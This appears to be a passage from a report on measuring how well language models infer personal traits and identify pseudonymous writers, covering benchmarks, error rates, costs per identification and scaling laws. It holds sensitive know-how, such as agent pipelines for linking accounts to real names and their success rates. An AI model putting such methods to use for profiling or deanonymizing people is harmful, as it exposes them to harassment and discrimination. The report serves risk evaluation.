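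Attackers and testers can both partly get around poor calibration by asking the same question ten times and keeping the answers that agree. Testers could then report recall at a fixed precision, such as the share of all photographs that a model places within 1 km when its least certain answers are discarded until 90% of the rest are correct. In the example, that share is 18% for the model that marks its best guesses, but it could be close to zero for the model that expresses equal confidence in every answer.

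## Measuring what models infer from a person's writing

A tester can check a model's guess about where a Flickr photograph was taken against the photograph's coordinates, but Reddit comments don't come with the writer's age or income. Anyone who tests attribute inference from text has to find writers whose traits are public, invent writers, or rely on the judgement of people who have read the same comments.

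In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) relied on human judgement to label people's traits, and much later work on language models builds on their design. They searched 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments for eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They recorded each trait they could infer, how certain they were and how hard it had been to infer. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases. The labelling took about 112 hours. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of.

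The models read each profile without the forum names and gave three guesses per trait, best first. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the first guess matches the label, and *top-3 accuracy* is how often any of the three does. GPT-4, the best of nine models, had 85.5% top-1 and 95.2% top-3 accuracy. Llama-2 7B, a small open-weight model, had 51% top-1 accuracy. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a hook turn, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre.

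Researchers have to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct. Staab and colleagues accepted a specific age if it was within five years of the label. If the label was Cleveland, they scored "Ohio" as less precise rather than correct. A correct location therefore usually means the right city, which is far coarser than the distances in most of the photograph tests.

The labellers were confident about only a quarter of the 4,160 facts in the dataset, which covered eight traits for each of 520 people. GPT-4's score of 85.5% is based only on that quarter, the facts that a careful reader could already work out. It does not count any wrong guesses about the rest, such as incomes the labellers were unsure of.

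The labels are also opinions. A second person relabelled about a quarter of the dataset, and the two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were confident about. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent errors were probably labelling mistakes. But if the labeller and the model both assume that anyone who writes about car engines is a man, the model's answer is scored as correct even when the writer is a woman.

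Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,900 Twitter users from an older competition that had recorded each writer's sex. GPT-4 correctly inferred the sex of 90.2% of them, compared with 97.8% of the Reddit writers whose sex the labellers could tell. The platforms differ, but part of the gap probably comes from Twitter users whose writing contains few clues to their sex.

### Newer models and better methods

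*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that divides the work of profiling a person among four copies of a model. One plans, one collects posts, one extracts traits from ten posts at a time, and one resolves contradictions. With GPT-4, AutoProfiler profiled a Twitter user in about 30 seconds. The paper estimates that the same job would take a person an hour.

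*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* says AutoProfiler extracts traits with 85 to 92% accuracy. In Du and colleagues' results, that range matches a different task, in which GPT-4 had to name famous Twitter users from their inferred profiles. (Accuracy on that task was 95% when GPT-5 did the profiling.) Trait accuracy on Twitter was 82 to 91%, depending on the model and the group of users. For the famous users, a separate copy of GPT-4 checked whether each trait was consistent with the information it already had about the person, which is a weak test. For researchers and PhD students, the team compared the traits with public homepages.

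Du and colleagues also used SynthPAI, a set of comments by 300 invented people whose traits are therefore known. The table shows top-1 accuracy on Staab and colleagues' Reddit profiles and on SynthPAI.

| Trait | GPT-4, Reddit | GPT-4, SynthPAI | GPT-5, SynthPAI | GPT-4 with AutoProfiler, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
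| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 89.6% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 88.1% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 80.6% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 95.4% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 81.0% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 75.6% |

On SynthPAI, GPT-4 averages 78% across the eight traits when it gets all of a person's comments in a single prompt. Replacing it with GPT-5 raises the average to 80%, while adding AutoProfiler to GPT-4 raises it to 87%. A developer who tested a new model with one plain prompt would therefore underestimate what someone could do with it, and could even underestimate what was possible with the previous model.

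Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the dataset has the same name. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 61% on SynthPAI with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much newer model than GPT-4. For location it reports 33%, where Du and colleagues report 80%. *Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports around 50% for open-weight models before any defence is applied. These lower scores probably don't mean that models have become worse at inference since 2023, because the researchers prepared the texts, wrote the prompts and scored the answers in different ways. A threshold of "85% accuracy" therefore has no clear meaning unless it specifies all of these.

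(An agent that starts from a name has an easier job, because it can look facts up. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, report over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes and for less than $3 a person.)

### Finding 1,697 homes

Location is the only trait on the list that testers can score in kilometres. For its September 2026 test, Anthropic used GeoText, a collection of geotagged tweets from 2010, and gave each model one week of a user's posts. It defined a user's home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which they tweeted most. Dropping users without a clear home left 1,697 users. The models could search the web, within limits.

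Mythos Preview had the lowest median error, 20.1 km, followed by Mythos 5 (20.9 km), Opus 5 (21.7 km), Kimi K3 (26.4 km), the open-weight model GLM 5.2 (31.0 km) and Sonnet 5 (31.3 km). Guessing New York City every time would have given 727 km. *Twitter User Geolocation Using a Unified Text and Network Prediction Model* (Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin, 2015) reports median errors of 298 to 425 km for earlier systems that used only the text of the same collection. Those systems had to predict where a user sent their first tweet, which need not be near home. The easier target therefore explains part of the improvement, but a more than tenfold drop is too large for it to be the main explanation.

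An error of 20 km usually means that the model found the right metropolitan area. A circle with that radius covers about 1,260 km², which would contain over a million people at a density of 1,000 per square kilometre. A stranger with no other information couldn't use this to find the writer, but a former partner might be able to.

At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Anthropic examined how:

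- 95 had given themselves away by mentioning a dormitory, a named venue, a street, a ZIP code or something similar.
- 17 had named no such place, but their slang, transit lines, sports teams, broadcasters and local events were enough.
- 23 were mostly lucky guesses, in which the model named the centre of a city and the user happened to live near it.

Without the lucky guesses, the share falls to 6.6%. The share also combines the successes of six models, and someone searching for a real person would not know which model's answer to trust.

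GeoText has been public since 2010, so the models might have seen it in training. To check, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 other users and asked where those people lived. The median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from always guessing New York. A monitor also blocked any search that contained a pseudonym or a run of words copied from a post. The test and the monitor make it unlikely that the models looked up the answers or remembered them by pseudonym. They don't entirely rule out that a model recognised the wording of a tweet and remembered something about its author.

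The users are not typical either, because everyone in the collection had chosen to share coordinates. Someone who deliberately hides their location will probably also avoid naming their dormitory. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) warns that accuracy figures from such data may be too high or too low for some kinds of author.

### Why the models scored so alike

The worst median error in this test was only 1.6 times the best, whereas on photographs the same company's results differed by a factor of ten. The most likely reason is that the tweets contain too little information for a better model to use. No model can work out someone's street from a week of tweets about a song and a bad date, for example. *Exploiting Text and Network Context for Geolocation of Social Media Users* (2015) reports that GeoText has around 380,000 tweets from 9,500 users, or about 40 each.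 At 140 characters per tweet, that is at most about 1,000 words per user, compared with roughly 36,000 for each Reddit user that AutoProfiler profiled.

Indirect clues seem to be enough to infer a person's city but seldom their street. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to mask places, organisations, addresses and other identifying details in their dataset of Reddit comments. GPT-4 still inferred the location correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 86% before masking. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, 95 of the 112 users whom the models located by more than luck had named a specific place. A more capable model may recognise more dialects, but it can't recover a street name that the user never wrote.

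Anthropic suspects its restrictions lowered the scores. It thinks models would find people more accurately if they could search freely, try to identify the user and build a dossier over many turns. It also thinks the gap between the strongest models and the rest might then grow.

There is good reason to expect greater accuracy. *Semi-supervised User Geolocation via Graph Convolutional Networks* (Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin, 2018) cites an earlier method whose median error on the GeoText dataset fell from 389 km to 61 km when it could also use the record of who mentioned whom. This information from outside the tweets probably helped far more than a closer reading of them would have. A model that discovers a user's name may likewise find an address that appears in none of their posts.

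Less evidence supports a widening gap between strong and weak models. Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler with six models, from Llama-3 to GPT-5. Every model's average on SynthPAI rose, but the gap between the best and the worst went from 13 percentage points to 12. In naming famous Twitter users, the gap shrank from 15 points to 10. AutoProfiler doesn't search the web, though, and a strong model may have a bigger advantage in a long investigation with many false leads than in sorting through comments. Anthropic's prediction could be right, but the company's test gives no direct evidence for it. A threshold based on a week of tweets and restricted search would put most current models on the same side.

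### Rare traits and false alarms

A model that is 90% accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an insurer wants to know which of 10,000 forum users have an illness that affects 2% of them. The model's *sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of people with the illness whom it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of people without the illness whom it doesn't flag. If both are 90%, the model flags 180 of the 200 people who are ill and 980 of the 9,800 who are not, so only about 16% of the 1,160 people it flags are ill.

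In general, if a fraction *b* of people have the trait, the precision is

sensitivity × *b* / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)).

Raising specificity to 99% cuts false alarms to 98 and raises precision to about 65%. The table also includes a cautious model and one that never flags anyone.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
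| 90% | 90% | 180 | 980 | 16% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 99% | 180 | 98 | 65% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 40 | about 10 | 80% | 98.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | – | 98.0% |

Accuracy ranks these models strangely. The model that never flags anyone would cross a 95% accuracy threshold, while the one that wrongly labels 980 people as ill would not. An insurer has more reason to act on the cautious model's flags than on the second model's, even though the cautious model is less accurate.

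The base rate *b* depends on where someone searches. On a support forum where 20% of users have the illness, the first model's precision would be 69% instead of 16%. A developer can measure sensitivity and specificity before release, but to estimate precision it must also assume a base rate for the people who will be searched.

None of the tests above provides these figures for the most sensitive traits. The eight traits that Staab and colleagues chose do not include health, religion or sexual orientation, and SynthPAI covers the same eight. AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 claims about each of 250 very active Reddit users, and more than half were sensitive, such as claims about health conditions or family troubles. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 claims against the posts and agreed with every one that the system had rated four or five out of five for confidence. But they didn't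 know who the users were, so they could only judge whether a post supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. Checking the claims a system makes also doesn't show how many people with a given illness it missed.

A better test would include many people who lack the trait and would let the model decline to answer. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) does the second. It tests what models infer from summaries of a user's past conversations, asking about 24 items and telling the model to answer "undetermined" if it has no basis for a choice. But a model's answers to direct questions may not match what it assumes at other times. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) therefore gives a model three facts about a user and asks what it can infer from them, then sets it tasks such as describing the user's apartment, to see what it makes up.

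False positives also harm people. The insurer in the example may turn away 980 healthy people along with 180 ill ones, and none of the healthy people would know why. Wrong guesses about a photograph's location are usually harmless because they send the searcher to the wrong place, but a wrong guess about a trait stays attached to the person.

### Why traits have no common scale

Inferences about traits can't be ranked by precision the way location estimates can. An error of 100 m is smaller than an error of 1 km everywhere, even though the number of people within that distance varies. Guessing an age to within five years is in some sense more precise than guessing that someone is gay, but it is rarely more dangerous. Two guesses that score the same on a test can also differ in danger because of where the person lives. Inferring a man's orientation may reveal nothing new in a city where he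 is openly gay, but the same inference from similar posts could put a man in prison in a country that criminalises homosexuality.

A threshold for traits therefore needs a list of the traits that matter, with a minimum sensitivity and specificity for each. A single average across traits could rise because a model became better at guessing education while its ability to infer illness stayed the same, though some developers may prefer an average because it is simpler. Privacy law already lists some sensitive traits, but a list written for one country will omit traits that are dangerous to reveal in another.

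Traits do have a common scale when the purpose is to narrow down who a writer might be. Learning someone's sex roughly halves the anonymity set, while learning a trait that 2% of people have divides it by 50, whether that trait is an illness or a taste for an obscure sport. But this works only if the inferences are right. The hospital in the earlier example used three traits to narrow 3,000 employees to ten. If each inference were 90% likely to be correct and the errors were independent, all three would be correct only 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the blogger would not be among the ten employees whose managers the hospital questions.

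## Getting from inferred facts to a named person

A rough location, a trait or a job rarely identifies anyone on its own, but a few such facts together can. A fact that fits one person in *k* provides log₂ *k* *bits* of information, and each bit halves the number of candidates. The earlier circle of 1 km radius in a city district holds about 15,700 people, so picking out one of them takes log₂ 15,700, or about 14 bits. Three more facts of the kind that models infer from text are enough to supply those 14 bits.

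| What the guesser knows | Fits | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives within the circle | – | – | 15,700 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 7,850 |
| Birth year | 1 in 80 | 6.3 | 98 |
| Has an uncommon job | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | about 1 |

Adding up bits like this assumes that the facts are independent, so that knowing one doesn't change the odds of another, but real facts seldom are. For example, if only women aged 25 to 64 do the job, the 157 of them in the circle are spread over 40 birth years, so about four share any one year, rather than the one predicted in the table. Dependence can also make a person stand out more than the sum suggests, as with a 40-year-old in a retirement community.

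Even if the facts are independent, the target may not be the only person who fits them. "About one" is how many other residents will fit by coincidence, on average, so the chance that nobody else does is only about 37%. Three more bits, such as a fact that is true of one person in eight, would raise that chance to about 88%.

### ZIP code, birth date and sex

The best-known result of this kind is from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), which used the 1990 census to estimate that 87% of Americans were probably the only person with their combination of five-digit ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Replacing the ZIP code with the town lowered the figure to 53%, and using the county lowered it to 18%. Hospital records that states shared with researchers often contained all three facts without a name. For $20, Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts,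 which gave the same facts for 54,805 voters, with their names and addresses. Anyone with both files could look for people who appeared in each.

The 87% figure is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the calculation and got 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. Golle couldn't fully explain the difference, but suspected that the 1990 figures for ZIP codes gave ages only in five-year bands.

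Golle's method also shows how much the exact birthday adds. The median American under 50 shares a ZIP code, sex and birth year with about 200 people. If *n* people share all three and birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the chance that a given person has a birthday to themselves is

(364/365)<sup>*n*−1</sup>,

which is 58% for *n* = 200. Without the day and month, only 0.2% of Americans are unique.

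*Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* calculates that ZIP code, sex and birth date together carry 29.7 bits of information. That is more than the 28 to 29 bits needed to tell all Americans apart, yet by Golle's figures more than a third of them share their combination with someone else. This happens partly by coincidence and partly because people of similar age cluster in the same places. A 19-year-old woman in the university town of College Station, Texas, shared her ZIP code, sex and birth year with 3,744 others.

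Attaching names is even harder. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes how Sweeney's team later tried to name 579 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project who had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team named 241 of them (42%) using voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

### What a model adds

Sweeney could match her files because both had a column for the birth date. Forum posts aren't organised into columns, so somebody had to read them, decide which details mattered and search for a person who fitted. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) argues, much as Anthropic does, that the labour and expertise this took were the real protection for people whose names had been removed from data.

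They compared models with a classical method that Narayanan and Shmatikov published in 2008 for identifying people from anonymous Netflix film ratings. Each test supplied a few of one user's ratings, with errors added to the stars and dates, and a pool of 1,000 anonymous users that included the same person. With eight ratings, the classical method and GPT-5 both found at least 98% of users. With only two, GPT-5 found 79.2% and the classical method 56.0%, while Claude 4.5 did no better than the classical method. GPT-5 had only plain-language instructions, whereas the 2008 method took specialists to design.

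Identifying people from their posts is a less structured task than matching ratings. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tested whether an agent, a model that can search the web and decide its own next steps, could do it. The researchers took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 users, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases, for a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

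The agent's success depended partly on the search engine, so the researchers ran another experiment with a fixed candidate pool to isolate the model's contribution. They tried to match the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles to their accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system has four stages. *Extract* summarizes a person's traits from their posts. *Search* compares the summaries numerically and makes a shortlist. *Reason* has a model read the shortlist and either pick an account or decline. *Calibrate* uses the model's stated confidence to decide which picks to keep.

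| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Having a model read the shortlist doubled recall at 90% precision and increased it tenfold at 99%. This step therefore finds more matches and makes it much easier to tell which ones are right, which a harasser who wants to avoid accusing strangers needs to do.

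But the classical method's 0.1% is a poor baseline for marginal risk. The researchers had to adapt the method to a list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and it performed poorly. The realistic alternative to a model is a person reading the posts, and nobody measured how many of the 987 a patient investigator would have found.

Successful matching depends on how much people write as well as on the method used. In a third experiment, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

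### Real interviews and invented accounts

Anthropic has published 125 interviews in which scientists describe how they use AI, with identifying details removed. The same research team ran its agent on the 33 interviews that discussed the scientist's past research, and it named 11 people. The researchers compared each with the transcript, judged nine to be right and rejected two because details conflicted. The test is more realistic because these scientists had not linked their interviews to their identities, but there is no list of true names to check the nine against.

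Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried all 1,250 interviews in the collection, most of them with people in other jobs. They counted a match only if repeated runs kept arriving at the same person, and found 43, or 3.4%. (Agreement between runs isn't proof, since a model can make the same mistake every time.)

Testing models on invented people solves the problem of missing answers, because the test's creators know which accounts belong to whom. Anthropic generated 200 tasks about fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, in which models had to link accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook that belonged to the same person. Mythos Preview, the model that needed 11 minutes for about 2.5 hours' worth of reading, did best. Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind when the evidence was noisier and the characters were more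 careful. Anthropic uses the scores only to compare models, because the posts contain artificial, repetitive phrasing.

### When the target may not be in the pool

Every LinkedIn profile in the matching experiment had an account somewhere among the 89,000. A real searcher seldom has that assurance. A company that looks for an anonymous critic among its staff may be looking for somebody who never worked there. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* therefore gives a formula for precision that depends on π, the chance that a target is in the candidate pool:

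precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*m* + (1 − π)*f*).

Here *R* is recall. The false match rate, *m*, is the share of targets in the pool for whom the method names the wrong person. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of targets outside the pool for whom it names anybody. If *R* is 0.5, *m* is 0.02 and *f* is 0.01, the results for 10,000 targets are as follows.

| π | Targets in the pool | Right names | Wrong names, target in pool | Wrong names, target absent | Precision |
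|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 50 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 90 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 99 | 33% |

The method is equally good in every row. At π = 0.01, two out of three names are wrong because nearly all the targets are people it could never have found. The same effect made most of the insurer's flags wrong when an illness was rare.

A searcher can respond by acting only on the strongest matches. The researchers report that with a strict enough cut-off, their method keeps a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 is in the pool. That result is fragile. It requires a false positive rate of about one in a million, and they tested only about 5,000 targets who had no match. Even one false positive among those 5,000 would have pulled precision far below 90%, so they must have seen none at that cut-off. But seeing none in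 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, at which fewer than 2% of the names would be right. (Recall also falls as the pool grows, which is a separate problem.)

### Are the test subjects too easy to find?

Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile probably doesn't mind being found, and may write more freely about jobs and projects than someone with a secret to keep. Removing the link afterwards doesn't change how they wrote. The researchers accept this objection and expect their recall figures to be too high for real pseudonymous users.

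Wen and Li's results suggest that the difference is large. Besides the 1,250 real interviews, they tested models on 822 synthetic ones, each based on public information about a real person who had revealed their identity on Reddit. The best models identified 47 to 48% of these people, about 14 times the 3.4% in the real interviews. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Wen and Li ran the real interviews through a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and required agreement between runs. But another small model, GPT-5 Mini, identified the person in 25 to 39% of the synthetic interviews, so model size can't explain most of the gap. Ko and colleagues' agent also had little success with ordinary text, identifying one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations chosen for their private content.

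*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* replies that false positive rates should carry over even if recall does not. A well-calibrated method should not make more wrong guesses about hard targets, because it can decline to answer. Wen and Li's figures by occupation allow a rough check. Averaged across models, confident guesses correctly identified 51% of professors, whose work is listed publicly, and only 6% of actors. Confident guesses were right 90% of the time for professors and 48% of the time for actors. This implies about six wrong names per 100 interviews in both groups.

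That supports the reply, at least among people who had revealed their identities. But precision falls if wrong guesses stay equally common while right ones become rare. In the example above, cutting recall from 0.5 to 0.05 at π = 0.5 lowers precision from 94% to about 63%, with no change in either error rate. A developer can therefore more safely assume that the number of wrong accusations in a test will hold elsewhere than that nine names in ten will still be right.

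*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) avoids self-disclosed accounts by using about 15,000 anonymous reviews that were written for a 2020 machine-learning conference and never made public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer from the text of a single review 55% of the time, without web search or a list of candidates. So people who intend to stay anonymous can be easy to identify too, but only if the model was trained on their other writing. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all.

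### The price of a name

If each attempt costs *c*, the average cost of a correct identification is

*c* / (π*R*).

In the Hacker News test, 338 attempts at $1 to $4 each produced 226 correct names, so each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6. With π = 0.01 and *R* = 0.5, only one attempt in 200 succeeds, so a correct name costs $200 to $800. The searcher also gets two wrong names for each correct one and may have to pay someone to work out which is correct.

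*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the price of AI agents with that of people. Agents and professional investigators tried to answer intrusive questions about the families, relationships and locations of consenting volunteers, and the agents did as well at one eighteenth of the cost. According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026), the agents cost $16 and the investigators almost $300. The agents also wrote longer dossiers for about $100 each. Volunteers who read their own dossiers gave a median estimate of 30 hours for a person to produce the same thing.

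This experiment measures how much an agent can find out about someone, which is a different skill from identifying the person behind a pseudonym. Still, some of its findings show how a weak clue can lead to a home address. In one case, the agent worked out a volunteer's street and house number from the name of the family's email domain, though the volunteer doubted that the address was recorded anywhere online.

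A good investigator could have made the same deduction. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* similarly concludes that the models in its study use the same signals a skilled person would recognise, but change the cost of using them. Naming a reviewer from one page of text is a partial exception, because a close colleague might recognise the style, but no investigator has read enough to do it for thousands of strangers.

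A threshold based on whether a model can identify people whom an expert could not would therefore miss most of the change. For $1,000, someone could have investigators answer Paleka and colleagues' questions about three people, or have agents answer them about 60. A threshold on the cost per correctly identified person would capture that difference, provided that it also specified the required precision and the chance that a target is in the pool. Otherwise, a developer could report a cost of $6 per name from a test in which every target was in the pool, even though a real searcher using the same model would spend hundreds of dollars per name and wrongly identify two strangers in the process.

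## Predicting whether identification works in a larger population

The Netflix test had 1,000 candidates and the Hacker News test about 89,000. Identifying which adult in a country wrote a post may involve tens of millions of candidates. Accuracy falls as the pool grows because more people happen to resemble the target, just as the unicity of phone records fell when Farzanehfar and colleagues added people to the dataset. A developer can't assemble a test pool of 50 million people with known identities before every release, so it has to predict the result from a smaller test.

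The same problem arises for any classifier that must choose among many possible answers. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) simplifies it by assuming that the classifier models each candidate separately. A language model that compares the candidates on a shortlist doesn't fit that assumption. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) instead predicts correctness (κ) from the sizes of anonymity sets.

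### Correctness as a count of groups

Suppose a method matches people on fixed facts, such as town and date of birth, and picks at random when several people fit. A person in an anonymity set of four then has a one in four chance of being correctly identified, and κ is the average of these chances. If ten people fall into sets of one, one, two and six,

κ = (1 + 1 + 2 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/6) / 10 = 0.4.

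Every set adds exactly 1 to the sum, whatever its size, so κ is the number of sets divided by the number of people. (Unicity would be 0.2, because it gives no credit for lucky guesses.)

Predicting κ therefore means predicting how many different sets will turn up as the pool grows. If a randomly chosen person belongs to set *i* with probability π<sub>*i*</sub>, the chance that a pool of *n* people includes anyone from that set is 1 − (1 − π<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of sets, so

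κ(*n*) = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − (1 − π<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>].

Nobody knows all the probabilities. Rocher and colleagues assume that they follow a Pitman-Yor process, a flexible family of distributions with two parameters, *d* and α. The expected correctness is then

κ(*n*) = (1/(*nd*)) × [Γ(1 + α) Γ(*n* + *d* + α) / (Γ(*d* + α) Γ(*n* + α)) − α],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. (The paper's other version of this formula has a sign error and gives −1 for a pool of one person.)

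*d* and α have no obvious meaning, so the paper replaces them with two quantities that do:

- *Entropy*, *h*, is the average amount of information that the matching facts carry about a person. More information means more and smaller sets, so the method keeps working in larger pools.
- *Tail complexity*, γ, describes how uneven the sets are. It is −1 when all sets are equally likely and 0 when their probabilities fall off geometrically, which is a light tail. At 1 the tail is heavy, with some very common sets and an endless supply of rare ones.

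The conversion uses ψ, the derivative of the logarithm of Γ: *h* = ψ(α + 1) − ψ(1 − *d*), and γ = (ψ(1) − ψ(1 − *d*)) / *h*. These formulas give *h* in natural units, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

A tester needs to measure κ for at least two pool sizes, and can create the smaller pools by drawing subsets of the largest. The tester then fits *h* and γ to the measurements and uses the resulting curve to estimate κ for any larger *n*.

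In the paper's example, a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000, and the law predicts about 21% in a pool of 10,000. A simplified version with a fixed number of equally likely sets, 2,155, shows why the drop is so steep. With 100 people, few share a set, and κ is 0.98. With 1,000 people, about 800 of the sets are occupied, and κ is 0.80. With 10,000 people, nearly all the sets are occupied, so κ is about 2,155 / 10,000, or a little over 0.21.

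The result at 1,000 people would not have been enough to predict this. The table applies the formula to three methods that all identify 80% of people in a pool of 1,000.

| Pool | Equal sets (γ = −1) | Light tail (γ = 0) | Heavy tail (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 97% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 34% | 74% |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 1.2% | 63% |

Of the three methods, the heavy-tailed one does worst in the smallest pool and best in the largest. A developer that compared them only on small tests would therefore wrongly worry more about the other two.

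The number of victims can rise even as the percentage identified falls. The heavy-tailed method identifies about 7,400 people (74%) in the pool of 10,000 and 630,000 (63%) in the pool of a million. A threshold on marginal risk therefore has to account for the number of people identified.

### How good are the predictions?

Rocher and colleagues fitted the law to 476 curves of κ against pool size. Of the total, 400 curves (150 of them from artificial data) were for exact matching on fixed facts, such as census answers or browser settings. Another 18 were for sparse matching, where the searcher knows a few items from a long record, such as some of the apps on a phone. The other 58 were for machine-learning methods that recognise people by their faces, movements, contacts or writing. The law has a mathematical basis only for exact matching, and its fit to the other curves is purely empirical.

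They tested prediction by hiding the results for large pools and trying to forecast them from the results for small ones. They left out curves that were still near 100% or already near zero where the hidden part began. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Forecast | Exact | Sparse | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 10 times larger | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
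| Pool 100 times larger | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| Pool 1,000 times larger | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 |
| Random guess, 1,000 times larger | 34.7 | 34.5 | 28.7 |

The random guess in the last row is any number between zero and the last measured κ. The law is useful for a pool ten times larger and still informative for one a hundred times larger, but at a thousand times it is hardly better than guessing. The errors for machine learning matter most because language models belong in that column. If the forecast is 30% and the typical error is ten points, the actual value could easily be 20% or 40%.

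According to the University of Oxford's *Pioneering new mathematical model could help protect privacy and ensure safer use*, the method extrapolates up to ten times better than earlier rules of thumb. That is about right for sparse matching if the method is compared with a rule based on entropy alone. Compared with the best rival curve for each kind of matching, the method's errors on pools ten times larger were smaller by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9.

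### Why 33 bits are not enough

According to a popular rule, 33 bits of information are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because they can distinguish about 8.6 billion possibilities, more than the number of people alive.

The rule fails even in its best case, when all sets are equally likely. If 7.53 billion people, the paper's figure for the world population, fall at random into 8.6 billion such sets, many sets stay empty while others receive two or three people. Only 42% of people are then alone in their set, and κ is 67%. With a heavy-tailed distribution, 33 bits give a κ of only 38%.

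Entropy is an average, so it can be high because some people are extremely distinctive, even when many others are not. A rare surname carries far more bits than a common one, but those extra bits don't help a searcher identify someone called Smith. When Rocher and colleagues calculated κ from the full data for their 400 exact-matching datasets, the entropy rule was off by 18.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for their own model.

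The previous section's calculation, which used a district, a sex, a birth year and an uncommon job to narrow the population to about one person, is an entropy rule of this kind. It is a quick way to see which clues narrow the search most, but a threshold should not depend on it.

### Sudden or gradual success

The shape of the tail also determines how κ changes when a model improves. If the pool stays at one million people and the improved model extracts more information about each of them, the formula gives these values of κ.

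| Information | Light tail (γ = 0) | Heavy tail (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.4% | 15% |
| 15 bits | 7% | 28% |
| 20 bits | 58% | 38% |
| 25 bits | 97% | 46% |
| 30 bits | 99.9% | 53% |

If the tail is light, increasing the information from 15 to 25 bits takes the method from failing on nearly everyone to succeeding on nearly everyone. A birth year and one fact that is true of one person in 13 together provide about ten bits. If the tail is heavy, the same increase raises κ from 28% to 46%. For the world population, Rocher and colleagues calculate that 40 bits identify 99% of people if the tail is light and 45% if it is heavy.

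With a light tail, most people are about equally hard to find, so as methods improve, they become identifiable at around the same time. With a heavy tail, the difficulty varies more. Some people are distinctive enough for a poor method to find, while others have so many close matches that even an excellent method can't tell them apart.

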